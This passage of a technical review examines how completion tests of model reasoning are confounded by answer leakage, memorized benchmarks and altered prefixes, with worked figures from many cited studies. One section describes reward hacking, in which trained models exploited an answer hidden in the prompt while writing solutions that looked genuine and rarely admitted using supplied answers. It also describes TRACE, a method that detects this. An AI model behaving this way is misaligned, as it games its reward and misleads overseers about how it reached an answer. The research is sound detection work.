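| Qwen3-0.6B | receiver | 15.6% | 40.7% | 8.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | receiver | 36.7% | 62.0% | 24.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | receiver | 40.0% | 63.4% | 10.2% |

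ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out which name, phone model or other attribute belongs to each house.

When given the complete chain, the receivers almost matched their guides. The remaining gap, averaged over the twelve pairs and both modes, was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where formatting errors explain part of the gap. If a test used only complete chains, a model with 0.6 billion parameters would therefore appear to follow competition mathematics nearly as well as its guide.

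The results differ for shorter prefixes. For each receiver and chain, Cheng and colleagues recorded the first prefix from which the receiver's majority answer was correct. They counted only runs in which the guide was right and the receiver became right at some point.

On AIME, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came at or after the segment where the correct answer appeared. With Qwen3-4B as the guide, the four receivers' forced-answer curves were almost the same, although their unaided accuracy ranged from 16% to 46%. If the receivers had been working out the missing steps, the better ones should have scored higher.

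When receivers could continue reasoning freely, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the prefix. In one problem, the guide first stated the answer 70% of the way through its chain. When forced to answer without further reasoning, no receiver was correct before that point, and several switched to the right answer together. When they could keep reasoning, several were correct earlier, at different points in the chain.

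Detection errors move the two percentages in opposite directions. If the detector matches the answer by chance, it places the leak too early, which inflates the 94.5% and lowers the 88.1%. If it misses an answer written in another form, it places the leak too late, which has the opposite effects. The overlap of the curves doesn't depend on the detector, so it is good independent evidence that the forced answers on AIME mostly came from copying.

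### Whether the receivers needed the prefix

The 88.1% probably includes problems that the receivers could solve with no prefix, which would make it less impressive. Cheng and colleagues mention excluding such problems only for a later analysis of what the prefixes contained. The receivers average 34% on AIME without a prefix, so many of the early successes may have had nothing to do with the guide.

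Recording the first success also biases the result toward early positions, because each prefix gives the receiver another chance to be right. Suppose a receiver ignores the guide's reasoning until the answer appears at 70%, and its majority answer is right 30% of the time at each earlier position. Counting the empty prefix, it has seven chances before the answer appears. If these were independent, it would succeed at least once 92% of the time (1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92). A receiver that made no use of the partial reasoning could therefore produce a figure as high as 88.1%.

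The later analysis gives a better estimate. It covers 494 cases in which the receiver failed with no prefix but succeeded with a prefix that did not contain the answer. Three years of AIME provide 90 problems, so the twelve pairs make 1,080 combinations, of which these cases are 46%. If the receivers' results with no prefix matched their ordinary accuracy, they failed on about 708 combinations and then solved about 70% of those with a prefix that did not contain the answer.

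This looks very different from Li and Goyal's results, where success on problems that were hard for each model averaged 15% with the shortest prefixes and 39% with the longest. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies selected problems. If a receiver solves a problem on 40% of attempts and its wrong answers all agree, the correct answer would lose a vote among five attempts 68% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues would then count the problem as unsolved without a prefix. Li and Goyal kept only problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, so they would include this problem only 11% of the time.

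The studies also differ in scoring. Cheng and colleagues counted a success at any prefix before the leak, while Li and Goyal averaged over all completions at each prefix length. Together, the results suggest that partial reasoning helps a small model much more with problems near the limit of its ability than with problems well beyond it.

### What the useful prefixes contained

Cheng and colleagues had a DeepSeek model classify the 494 prefixes by the kind of help they gave. It labelled 235 as setting up an approach, 234 as containing concrete progress in a derivation, and 25 as mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the even split is approximate.

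One problem concerned a game in which players remove 1 or 4 tokens at a time. The prefix defined a losing position and explained how to find such positions from smaller ones, but the receiver still had to work through the small cases and count.

Another problem asks how many triples of nonnegative integers add up to 300 and satisfy a further equation. There the prefix had already reached

100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000

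Several steps remain. A solver has to notice that, because a + b + c = 300, this equation is the same as (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0. At least one of the numbers must then be 100, and counting the possibilities gives 601. A model that finishes from this prefix has done a substantial part of the reasoning itself, even though the guide did the first part of the algebra.

### Knowledge questions and logic puzzles

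On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the guide stated the answer. The receivers' curves already differed with no prefix and mostly kept their order until they converged near the end. This suggests that the receivers often relied on their own knowledge.

A model can also succeed by guessing. On a question with ten options, a model that guessed independently at random after each of seven prefixes would be correct at least once 52% of the time. An early first success on a multiple-choice question is therefore weak evidence that the model used either the prefix or its own knowledge.

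On ZebraLogic, 40.1% of the first correct forced answers came before the complete solution appeared. When they did, the guide had already filled in an average of 82.8% of the squares, so these answers may not show that the receivers were solving the rest of the puzzle. Many of the remaining squares may have followed by elimination. For example, if a puzzle has four houses and the prefix assigns phones to three of them, only one phone is left for the fourth.

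With free continuation, 77.1% of the first successes came before the complete solution, when the guide had filled in an average of 37.7% of the squares. The receivers could therefore succeed with much less information when they could continue reasoning. The caution about problems the receivers could already solve applies here too, especially to Qwen3-1.7B, which solves 62% of these puzzles unaided.

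### Correcting the success rate

An experimenter who knows how many prefixes leak the answer can estimate how the model does on the others. Let ℓ be the share of leaked prefixes, a the success rate on them and b the leak-free completion rate. Overall success is the weighted sum

S = ℓa + (1 − ℓ)b

and rearranging gives

b = (S − ℓa) / (1 − ℓ)

Li and Goyal report S and ℓ for every model and prefix length, but not a. The simplest assumption is that the model always succeeds when the prefix contains the answer, so a = 1. For Qwen3-1.7B with an 80% prefix, this gives b = (42.8 − 33.8) / 66.2, or 13.6%. The table also gives b if the model succeeds on only 77% of leaked prefixes.

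| Prefix | Success | Leaked | Leak-free rate if a = 1 | Leak-free rate if a = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.2% | 5.8% | 13.2% | 14.6% |
| 40% | 23.7% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 16.6% |
| 60% | 34.8% | 20.6% | 17.9% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 42.8% | 33.8% | 13.6% | 25.3% |

If every leaked case succeeds, leakage accounts for almost all of the rise from 18% to 43%. The success rate among leak-free cases stays between 13% and 18%, close to the baseline with no prefix. That baseline was at most 12.5% in the attempts Li and Goyal used to choose the problems, and it may be somewhat higher in new attempts.

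The same calculation gives little or no rise for most of the other models. Between the 20% and 80% prefixes, only R1-Llama-8B's leak-free estimate increases by more than two points, from 16.3% to 22.9%. R1-Qwen-32B's goes from 10.8% to 11.1%.

However, models sometimes fail even when the prefix contains the answer. R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0% of its problems with an 80% prefix, while 46.2% of the prefixes contained the answer. Setting a = 1, which assumes that leaked cases always succeed, gives an impossible leak-free rate of −5.9%. The model must have failed on at least 7% of the prefixes that contained the answer, and on more if it solved any problems whose prefixes did not. Li and Goyal report that models often fail to recognise correct reasoning, reject the answer and switch to a wrong line of reasoning.

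The value of 0.77 comes from *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gave five models complete reasoning chains that included the correct answer. The models averaged 77% accuracy. The test used the altered Chinese problems from *Recitation over Reasoning*. Models tend to give the standard problem's answer to these, so they may have been unusually ready to reject the correct one.

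Whether a model accepts a supplied answer also depends on how the prompt presents it. OpenAI's o3 scored 86.1% when the prompt included the correct answer, 43.7% when the prompt included it with a note that it might be wrong, and 7.2% when the prompt labeled it incorrect. With no answer in the prompt, o3 scored 25.9%.

For ordinary mathematics, the true value of a is probably higher than 0.77, since Cheng and colleagues' receivers almost matched their guides on AIME when they were given the whole chain. But an answer in the middle of a chain may look more tentative than one at the end. At an 80% prefix, each 10-point drop in a raises Qwen3-1.7B's leak-free estimate by about 5 points. Without measuring a, an experimenter can't tell whether this model's leak-free curve is flat or climbs from 15% to 25%.

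### Leaked prefixes remove the easier problems

Excluding problems whose prefix reveals the answer biases the sample, even if the leak detector is perfect. Guides tend to reach the answer sooner on easier problems, so these drop out first as the prefix gets longer. The leak-free rate at 80% therefore covers a harder set of problems than the rate at 20%, which can hide a real improvement.

Suppose a test has 50 easier and 50 harder problems, and no 20% prefix gives away the answer. The model finishes 20% of the easier problems and 4% of the harder ones, for an average of 12%. With an 80% prefix, it finishes 30% of the easier problems and 8% of the harder ones whose answers are still hidden. But the longer prefix gives away the answers to 40 of the easier problems and 10 of the harder ones. On the remaining 10 easier and 40 harder problems, the model's average is 12.4%. The longer prefix has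 raised success by half on the easier problems and doubled it on the harder ones, yet the average has hardly changed.

Following the same problems at every prefix length solves this. In this example, the 50 problems that remain leak-free at 80% had a success rate of 7.2% with the 20% prefix and 12.4% with the 80% prefix, a rise that was hidden before. However, this sample is smaller and harder, so it provides little information about the problems the guide solved quickly.

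Qwen3-1.7B's flat estimates therefore show that the steep rise in its raw scores is poor evidence that the extra reasoning helped, but they don't prove that the reasoning was useless. Determining whether it helped would require results for individual problems, with the leaks marked.

### Keeping the answer out

Experimenters can also prevent leakage when they construct the prefix. Zhou and Li applied a predictability check to their Countdown puzzles, where the model combines numbers to reach a target. The check scores whether the prefix reveals the rest of the expression after the opening. Openings such as "Let me try: 4 *" passed on all 150 puzzles, with a median score of 0. Prefixes containing the model's own complete, successful reasoning failed on all 150, with a median of 1, even when the final expression was missing.

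A text search would have missed that second kind of leak, because the prefix revealed the rest of the plan without containing the final expression. On 29 puzzles, one checkpoint reached a valid solution in 99.8% of attempts when the prefix was successful reasoning in ordinary language, and in 1.7% when the prefix just listed the numbers and the first operator.

The check suits Countdown because a program can list every solution, but it would be hard to apply to an AIME problem, which has no such list. It also excludes any prefix that reveals most of the plan, although an experimenter may want to supply a plan and test whether the model can carry it out.

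Answer masking hides the answer but keeps the rest of the chain. Wu and colleagues first gave each model the correct answer and collected the chain it wrote. They then had GPT-4o replace every mention of the answer with a placeholder. In another condition, they removed every sentence that revealed the answer. The table shows average accuracy for the five models tested in every condition, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

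| Added to the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 89.5% |
| A full chain with the answer | 77.0% |
| The chain with the answer masked | 57.8% |
| The chain without the revealing sentences | 46.5% |
| Nothing | 28.6% |

Masking lowers accuracy by 19.1 points when the same five models are tested on the same chains with and without the mask. The paper reports a drop of 26.9 points, but that figure is the difference between the average of ten models given only the answer and the average of five models given a masked chain.

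Wu and colleagues conclude that models depend mainly on the answer and that much of their reasoning may be rationalization after the fact. The drop is weak evidence for this, because any solver would do better when shown the answer. The chain also kept much of its benefit without the answer, raising accuracy by 17.8 points over the bare problem even after losing its most revealing sentences.

Some of that gain may still come from leakage. In the pen problem, masking would turn the last step into "9 × 4 =" and a placeholder, so the model would only have to do one multiplication. Removing whole sentences hides more, but it may also break the argument, so a model could fail because the text no longer makes sense. The gain measured with masking may therefore reflect both the reasoning and an incomplete hint.

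A simpler method is to place every cut before the first leak and measure prefix length as a share of the text before that point. No prefix then contains the answer, and every problem stays in the sample at every length, provided the guide reaches the answer. The method still depends on the detector to find the first leak, and the longest prefixes may leave only a trivial step. The halfway point on the horizontal axis also now marks half of the text before the answer first appears rather than half of the guide's whole chain.

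The most direct check is to pair every free continuation with a forced-answer run, in which the model must answer straight from the same prefix, as Li and Goyal did in their coding test. This detects partial leaks and answers stated in another form without any text search.

A correct forced answer doesn't always mean a leak. On AIME, correct forced answers nearly always came after the answer appeared, but on MMLU-Pro most of the first ones came before it. Discarding every problem with a correct forced answer would also remove problems whose answers the model already knew or could finish working out in a few forward passes. Interrupting the model can also cause a wrong forced answer, so the twin may miss some leaks.

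Agreement between models can help detect a leaked answer when the correct answer is unknown. On AIME, Cheng and colleagues found that 66.9% of the first agreements among all four receivers came after the prefix had given away the answer. The share rose to 91.7% when the same agreement had to last for two consecutive prefixes. Stable agreement on a competition problem may therefore mean that the models are taking the answer from the text.

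### Leakage during training

Leaked answers can also damage training that starts a model partway through a solution. In *PACE*, Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write shorter chains of thought. To protect the early reasoning steps, they gave the model the opening of a solution written by the initial model, using its shortest correct solution if it had one. They shortened this prefix steadily to nothing over the first 100 training steps, so a prefix that began at 1,024 tokens was 512 tokens long by step 50.

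They trained the model with four initial prefix lengths and then tested it on MATH500.

| Initial prefix | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| none | 90.2% |
| 256 tokens | 92.0% |
| 512 tokens | 93.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 90.3% |

The longest prefix removed almost all of the benefit. Feng and colleagues explain that 1,024 tokens were enough to hold some of the shorter solutions in full, including the answer, so the model could earn its reward without reasoning. This is plausible, since the initial model's solutions to the school problems in GSM8K averaged only 687 tokens. But a longer prefix also leaves the model less of each solution to write, and so less to learn from, which could lower accuracy even if the prefix never included the answer.

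A high success rate during such training can therefore be misleading, because the model is only practising copying when the prefix contains the answer. Measuring success without a prefix, as Feng and colleagues did after training, shows whether the model can solve the problems itself.

### Leakage through the prompt

The answer can also leak through the problem text. Suppose the pen problem is labeled "Problem 36". A model that has learned to use such labels can answer correctly with no steps supplied. Its completion curve starts high and stays flat, as it would if the model computed the answer quickly or remembered it from training. Checks on the prefix would miss this leak because it is in the problem text.

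Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, deliberately gave away the answer to study reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. In one set of mathematics problems, they disguised the correct answer in the prompt as a problem number. Models trained on these problems learned to use the number while writing what looked like ordinary solutions. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the number with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

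Their detection method, TRACE, forces answers along a model's own chain and records R(x), the average reward after a share x of the chain. The score is the area under this curve:

TRACE = ∫₀¹ R(x) dx

A model that earns a reward of 0.9 wherever its reasoning is cut off scores 0.9, while one that earns 0.1 until it has written 80% of its reasoning and 0.9 after that scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Wang and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the model has a shortcut, because it could earn the reward without most of the reasoning it wrote.

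In one example, the model had to count the irregular triangles that the corners of a cube can form. In its written reasoning, it first reached a wrong number and then appeared to correct itself. When forced to answer, however, it could give the number from the prompt long before this apparent correction.

A model can also succeed early because the problem is easy, so the method needs a baseline. Wang and colleagues used the average score of the same model before training, and they classified a response as hacking if the trained model scored above that average. A model that became better at mathematics might also need less of its chain, and its responses could then be wrongly classified as hacking. This did not happen in their experiments, where the scores of models trained without the loophole stayed low.

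In two tests, TRACE detected cheating better than models that read the reasoning chains and looked for signs of it. Each detector was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the answer in every prompt, TRACE came close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model reading the chains levelled off near 0.7. In a similar coding test, TRACE reached about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model reading the chains stayed below 0.1.

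A model that uses a supplied answer may not mention it, so a reader can't easily tell from the response whether the model used it. When Wu and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, the accuracy of ten models rose from 28% to 85%, but the models explicitly cited the answer in an average of only 20% of their responses.

Experimenters running a completion test should also look for leaks at k = 0. They can remove labels, metadata and other text that the problem doesn't need, or replace a suspicious number with a different one. If the forced answer changes to match the new number, the curve started high because the prompt leaked the answer.

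## When the model has seen the problem before

A model can finish a solution correctly without computing the answer, even if the prefix doesn't leak it. Suppose the model's training data contained the pen problem and its four-step solution. Given "3 × 8 = 24 pens. 24 − 6 = 18 pens remain", the model may recognize the text and write the rest from memory. Checking the prefix for leaked answers wouldn't catch this, because the 36 comes from the training data.

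If a model can recall a memorized solution only when given its opening lines, its completion curve rises as it is shown more of the solution, just as it would if the model were working out the answer. How steeply the curve rises depends on how much a longer excerpt improves recall.

### Longer cues bring back more text

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how often GPT-Neo models reproduced passages from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection used to train them. They gave a model the start of a passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Each doubling of the context length added about 10 percentage points.

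Those levels are high because the sample overrepresented passages that occur many times in the Pile. With passages drawn at random, the same model reproduced only about 7%, even after a 950-token prompt. A model can also complete some passages without having memorized them. A GPT-2 model of about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a different collection, completed about 6% of the main sample, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases.

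Later studies mostly found that longer cues increase recall. *Shared Path* (2025) found higher recall in multilingual models as the cue grew from 35 to 135 tokens, with a few exceptions. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that recall of four books in Llama's training data rose with cue length and then began to level off. For a book outside the training data, recall stayed at 0% at every length.

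Recall also depends on the cue's position. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that short cues at the very start of the context window produced the most recall, and longer ones produced less. When the cue began further into the window, models needed longer cues to recall much. A completion test is closer to this second case because the solution prefix comes after the problem text.

A long cue also makes recall harder to disrupt. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave to the next 32 tokens of a web page. The cues were 32, 64 or 128 tokens long, sometimes with another document in front. Longer cues raised the probability and made it depend less on the preceding document. An experimenter therefore can't rely on new instructions or other surrounding text to suppress recall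 once the cue is long.

These studies all tested recall of general text. A model continuing a worked solution can also compute any step it fails to recall, so partial recall may be enough for a correct answer.

### Cutting the question instead of the solution

A model that correctly finishes a partial solution may have memorized the solution or worked out the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by truncating the question instead. If the remaining text lacks essential conditions, the model cannot work out the answer, so a correct answer must come from memory or a guess.

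It was puzzling that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen2.5 models on MATH500 but did not help Llama. One possible explanation was that Qwen had already seen the benchmark and that training only made it easier for the model to recall the answers.

In one example, the prompt contained only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors, and answered that.

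The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the question exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. The column headings give the percentage of the question supplied.

| Model and benchmark | Exact, 40% | Exact, 60% | Exact, 80% | Answer, 40% | Answer, 60% | Answer, 80% | Answer, full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% | 41.2% | 53.6% | 63.8% | 72.2% |
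| Llama3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 7.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered almost three quarters as many MATH500 questions correctly when it saw 60% of each question as when it saw the full text. On AIME 2024, it answered four of the thirty questions correctly whether it saw 40% of each question or all of it. On the newer AIME 2025, it answered five correctly with the full question and none with 60% or less. When given 60% of the text of each question in the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, it reproduced none of the questions.

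The exact completions are better evidence of contamination than the answers. Qwen solved only 7% of the LiveMathBench problems with the full question, so its fall to 2% could hardly have been larger. The comparison with Llama has a similar weakness, because the Llama model solved only 1.6% of the full MATH500 questions in this set-up. It was a base model, not yet trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version solved 43.6% of the full questions and still solved 15.0% when it saw 60% of the text. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, so not every correct answer to a partial question should be treated as recall.

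The format of the prompt also affects the result. When Wu and colleagues put the partial questions in Qwen's chat format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer rate with 60% of each question shown fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. The chat format presents an unfinished question as a message that needs a reply, so the model may respond to it instead of completing it. A low score in one format therefore doesn't show that the model has never seen the problem.

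Even a high score shows only that the model has seen the problem, because a model that has memorized a question may still work out the answer when given the whole text.

### Arithmetic that no model has seen

Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate arithmetic expressions that could not be in the training data. It starts from the whole numbers 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes built from them, and joins smaller expressions at random with one of the four basic operations. It produced 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step expression equals 8586.00036544592, which a model is very unlikely to guess.

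With the chat format, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps grew. Without it, accuracy peaked at three steps and then declined. The product formula predicts a decline for a model that computes its answers, but it doesn't explain the peak at three.

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. This supports their explanation of the MATH500 result, although the two sets of problems differ in more than how familiar they are to the model. The arithmetic problems state every operation, so they test whether a model can calculate but not whether it can find a method. In a completion test on them, the model couldn't rely on remembered solutions, but the test couldn't show whether a prefix helps by revealing a plan.

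### Riddles and their altered twins

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used partial questions to study recall in stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so no trick is needed.

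The nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the twins. In a parallel experiment, 100 people scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the twins.

For the memory test, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and told it to continue word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot that also tried 20%, 50% and 60%. The first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle. At 60%, little text remained, and much of it was a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model could supply without knowing the riddle.

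In any test that cuts a fixed text, a longer opening gives the model a better cue but leaves it less to reproduce. This probably explains why Llama, given the first 80% of each MATH500 question, reproduced the rest exactly for 17.8% of them. Carlini and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the next 50 tokens, whatever the length of the cue.

The researchers scored each continuation by ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They counted a score of at least 0.8 as near-verbatim. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reached that score on 43% of the riddles, and Qwen3.5 397B did so on 3%. Models with higher near-verbatim rates also tended to be more accurate on the genuine riddles, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the nine models.

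That correlation alone is weak evidence that recall produced the answers, because more capable models may be better at both remembering text and solving riddles. The results for individual riddles are more convincing. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of answering correctly were 1.43 times as high on that riddle but 0.76 times as high on its twin. General ability should raise the odds on both, whereas a remembered answer would help with the riddle and mislead on the twin.

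Remembering a riddle did not always make a model get its twin wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the two highest recall rates and still solved 86% of the twins. The models had to answer without an extended reasoning mode and explain each answer in one sentence, so they may have relied on memory more than they would with time to reason.

### Recall with no steps supplied

Partial questions work poorly when the training data contained a reworded copy of the problem. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Zero-CoT Probe for such cases. The probe gives the model no solution steps and forces an immediate answer, which is the k = 0 end of the forced-answer curve. It compares accuracy on the original problems with accuracy on versions that have new wording and numbers but need the same steps.

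For example, in one original problem, a stack of six books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the model must find the number of pages per book, which is 160. In the new version, a stack of five notebooks is 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. If a model solves the original problems more often than the new versions, it has probably memorized a link between question and answer.

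The researchers tested two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models on training problems from GSM8K and MATH, which the models' developers had confirmed using. They also used GSM1K, a set similar to GSM8K that appeared after the models' training. The middle column shows results for questions with new wording but the original numbers.

| Model | Problems | Original | Reworded | Reworded and renumbered |
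|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH, seen | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH, seen | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K, seen | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K, new | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K, new | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |

On MATH, the two models scored 17 and 18 points lower with new numbers. On GSM1K, new numbers made little difference, so the new versions were not simply harder. Five students compared samples of both versions and judged them equally difficult in 93% of cases for GSM8K and 94% for MATH.

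When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its reasoning on GSM8K, it scored 95.8% on the original problems and 96.2% on the new versions, so the gap disappeared. Lan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning masks memorization. But both scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a gap, and harder problems might still show one. The researchers also supplied part of the reasoning chain, and the gap widened as they removed more of it. This kind of contamination therefore raises a forced-answer curve most at short prefixes, which flattens it.

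In a further experiment, a model was deliberately contaminated by training it on six paraphrases of each problem from half of Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. On a sample of 1,000 of these problems, its forced accuracy was 26.7% on the originals, which it had never seen in that wording, and 16.7% on the renumbered versions. On the held-out half, there was no clear gap between originals and renumbered versions.

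The probe summarizes its evidence in a score called Contamination Confidence. If p is the p-value for the drop in accuracy, and p is below about 0.37, the score is

C = B / (B + 1), with B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

For larger p-values, the score is 0.5. The score is an upper bound on the probability of contamination, assuming even odds beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 0.71, so a result that many researchers would call significant leaves considerable doubt. On MATH500, GPT-4o scored 0.98, with 38.0% on the originals and 32.9% on the new versions. GPT-5.1 scored 0.55, which is almost no evidence of contamination.

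*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* includes a control that addresses the same doubt about success at k = 0. The study tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on school word problems in 11 languages. For the control, it kept only questions that a model had solved without any reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, then changed one number in each so that the old answer should no longer be right.

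Without a reasoning chain, the models still gave the old answer for about 30% of the edited questions in most languages. This figure overstates memorization, since about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged and one match in ten attempts was enough to count. The study did not report how often the models found the new answer, so we can't tell whether a model that stopped giving the old answer had computed the new one or was just wrong. The Zero-CoT Probe results for renumbered problems are more informative. Qwen2.5-Math answered 31.3% of the renumbered MATH problems correctly without writing any steps, so recall of specific answers can't account for all of its success.

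The multilingual study also reworded the questions without changing the numbers. Accuracy without a chain was mostly above 70%, which the study presents as evidence of reasoning. The Zero-CoT Probe results weaken that inference, because a model can evidently recognize a reworded problem by its content. On MATH, rewording removed only 34% of Qwen2.5-Math's advantage on seen problems and 43% of DeepSeek-Math's.

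### Checking a completion test for recall

In a completion test, the most direct way to check whether the model has seen the problem before is to compare its continuation with the rest of the published solution. Some overlap is inevitable, since almost any correct continuation of the pen solution will contain "18 ÷ 2 = 9", whether or not the model has memorized it. Matching unusual phrasing, or an optional remark in the same place, is stronger evidence of memorization. The experimenter also needs a baseline, such as the overlap on problems published after the model's training.

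*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) corrects for common phrases by dividing the probability of a continuation after a prefix by its probability without the prefix. This works less well for mathematics. A correct next step follows logically from the prefix, so the ratio can be high whether the model remembers the step or works it out.

Low overlap doesn't rule out recall either.

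- Most studies count only exact matches, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out, so a single changed word can hide a remembered solution.
- The model may remember a different published solution. For passages that occurred 100 times in the Pile, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of continuations matched the expected text, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the collection.
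- If the experimenter rewords the problem, the overlap drops. With 40% of a MATH question, Qwen2.5-Math's best ROUGE-L score in 16 attempts fell from 0.62 on the original wording to 0.27 on a paraphrase.
- Later training can make a model less likely to repeat text. Given 60% of a MATH500 question, the base version of Qwen3-14B reproduced the rest exactly 43.6% of the time, and the chat version only 7.4%. The chat version still found the answer to 24.8% of these partial questions.

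New problems of matched difficulty avoid the need to recognize remembered text. The experimenter measures a completion curve on the old problems and another on the new ones, and compares the gains from k supplied steps:

[C_old(k) − C_old(0)] − [C_new(k) − C_new(0)]

If success rises from 40% to 75% on the old problems and from 30% to 55% on the new ones, the gain is 10 points larger on the old problems, which may be due to the prefix cueing memory. But if the model already recalls many old answers from the question alone, its success rate without a prefix, C_old(0), is high and the difference in gains shrinks. That difference can be zero even when recall affects success both with and without the prefix, so the success rates without a prefix need to be compared as well.

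It is hard to find newer problems that match the older ones in difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH500 but 7% of LiveMathBench, so LiveMathBench is a poor control for a completion curve. Changing the numbers in a problem keeps the steps the same, but the model may still remember the method, even if it doesn't remember the text. Results on two sets of renumbered school problems hint at this. Qwen2.5-Math immediately answered 33.2% of the renumbered GSM8K problems and 22.2% of the renumbered GSM1K problems, although the numbers were new in both. It may have learned the GSM8K methods in training, or the GSM1K problems may be harder to solve without writing out the steps.

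Lan and colleagues argue that a method that also works on new numbers is a real ability and should not count as contamination. That is reasonable when the aim is to find inflated benchmark scores. But template matching would also work on new numbers, so success on them doesn't show whether the model chose the method because it suited the problem.

A third check is to reword the prefix while keeping every value and step. If the success rate falls towards the rate with a shorter prefix, the exact wording probably served as a cue. An awkward or unfamiliar style could also cause the fall, so the experimenter should reword prefixes for new problems too and check whether success falls less on those. A steady success rate is only weak evidence against recall, because much recall survived when questions were reworded, and rewording can't detect a remembered method at all.

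An experimenter can detect a remembered method only by changing the problem so that the method no longer works, as Fascendini and colleagues did with the riddles. In the pen problem, Maya could keep half of all the pens she bought instead of half of those remaining. She would then keep 12 and sell 6, for 24 dollars. A model applying the remembered method would still halve the 18 and answer 36, even if it had never seen the original text.

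## Changing the prefix to see whether the model follows it

An experimenter can test whether a model uses the values in a prefix by changing one of them. A prefix in which the experimenter has changed a value or a step is called an altered prefix. Suppose the altered prefix in the pen problem ends with "24 − 6 = 20 pens remain" instead of the correct 18. A model that continues from it will halve the 20, calculate that 10 pens are sold and answer 40. Neither the question nor the original solution leads to 40, so that answer shows the model used the prefix.

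An answer of 36 is harder to interpret. The model may have memorized the answer during training, corrected the step to 24 − 6 = 18, or solved the problem from the question without using the prefix.

### Changing the question as well

The experimenter can resolve part of this by changing the question to match the prefix. If Maya gives away 4 pens, 20 remain and the correct answer is 40. The prefix now contains nothing to correct, so an answer of 36 points to recall of the original problem. But an answer of 40 no longer shows that the model used the prefix, because the model could also get 40 from the question alone, so the experimenter needs both versions to separate the three processes.

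| Pens given away in the question | Pens remaining in the prefix | Model recalls the old answer | Model continues from the prefix | Model works from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 6 | 20 | 36 | 40 | 36 |
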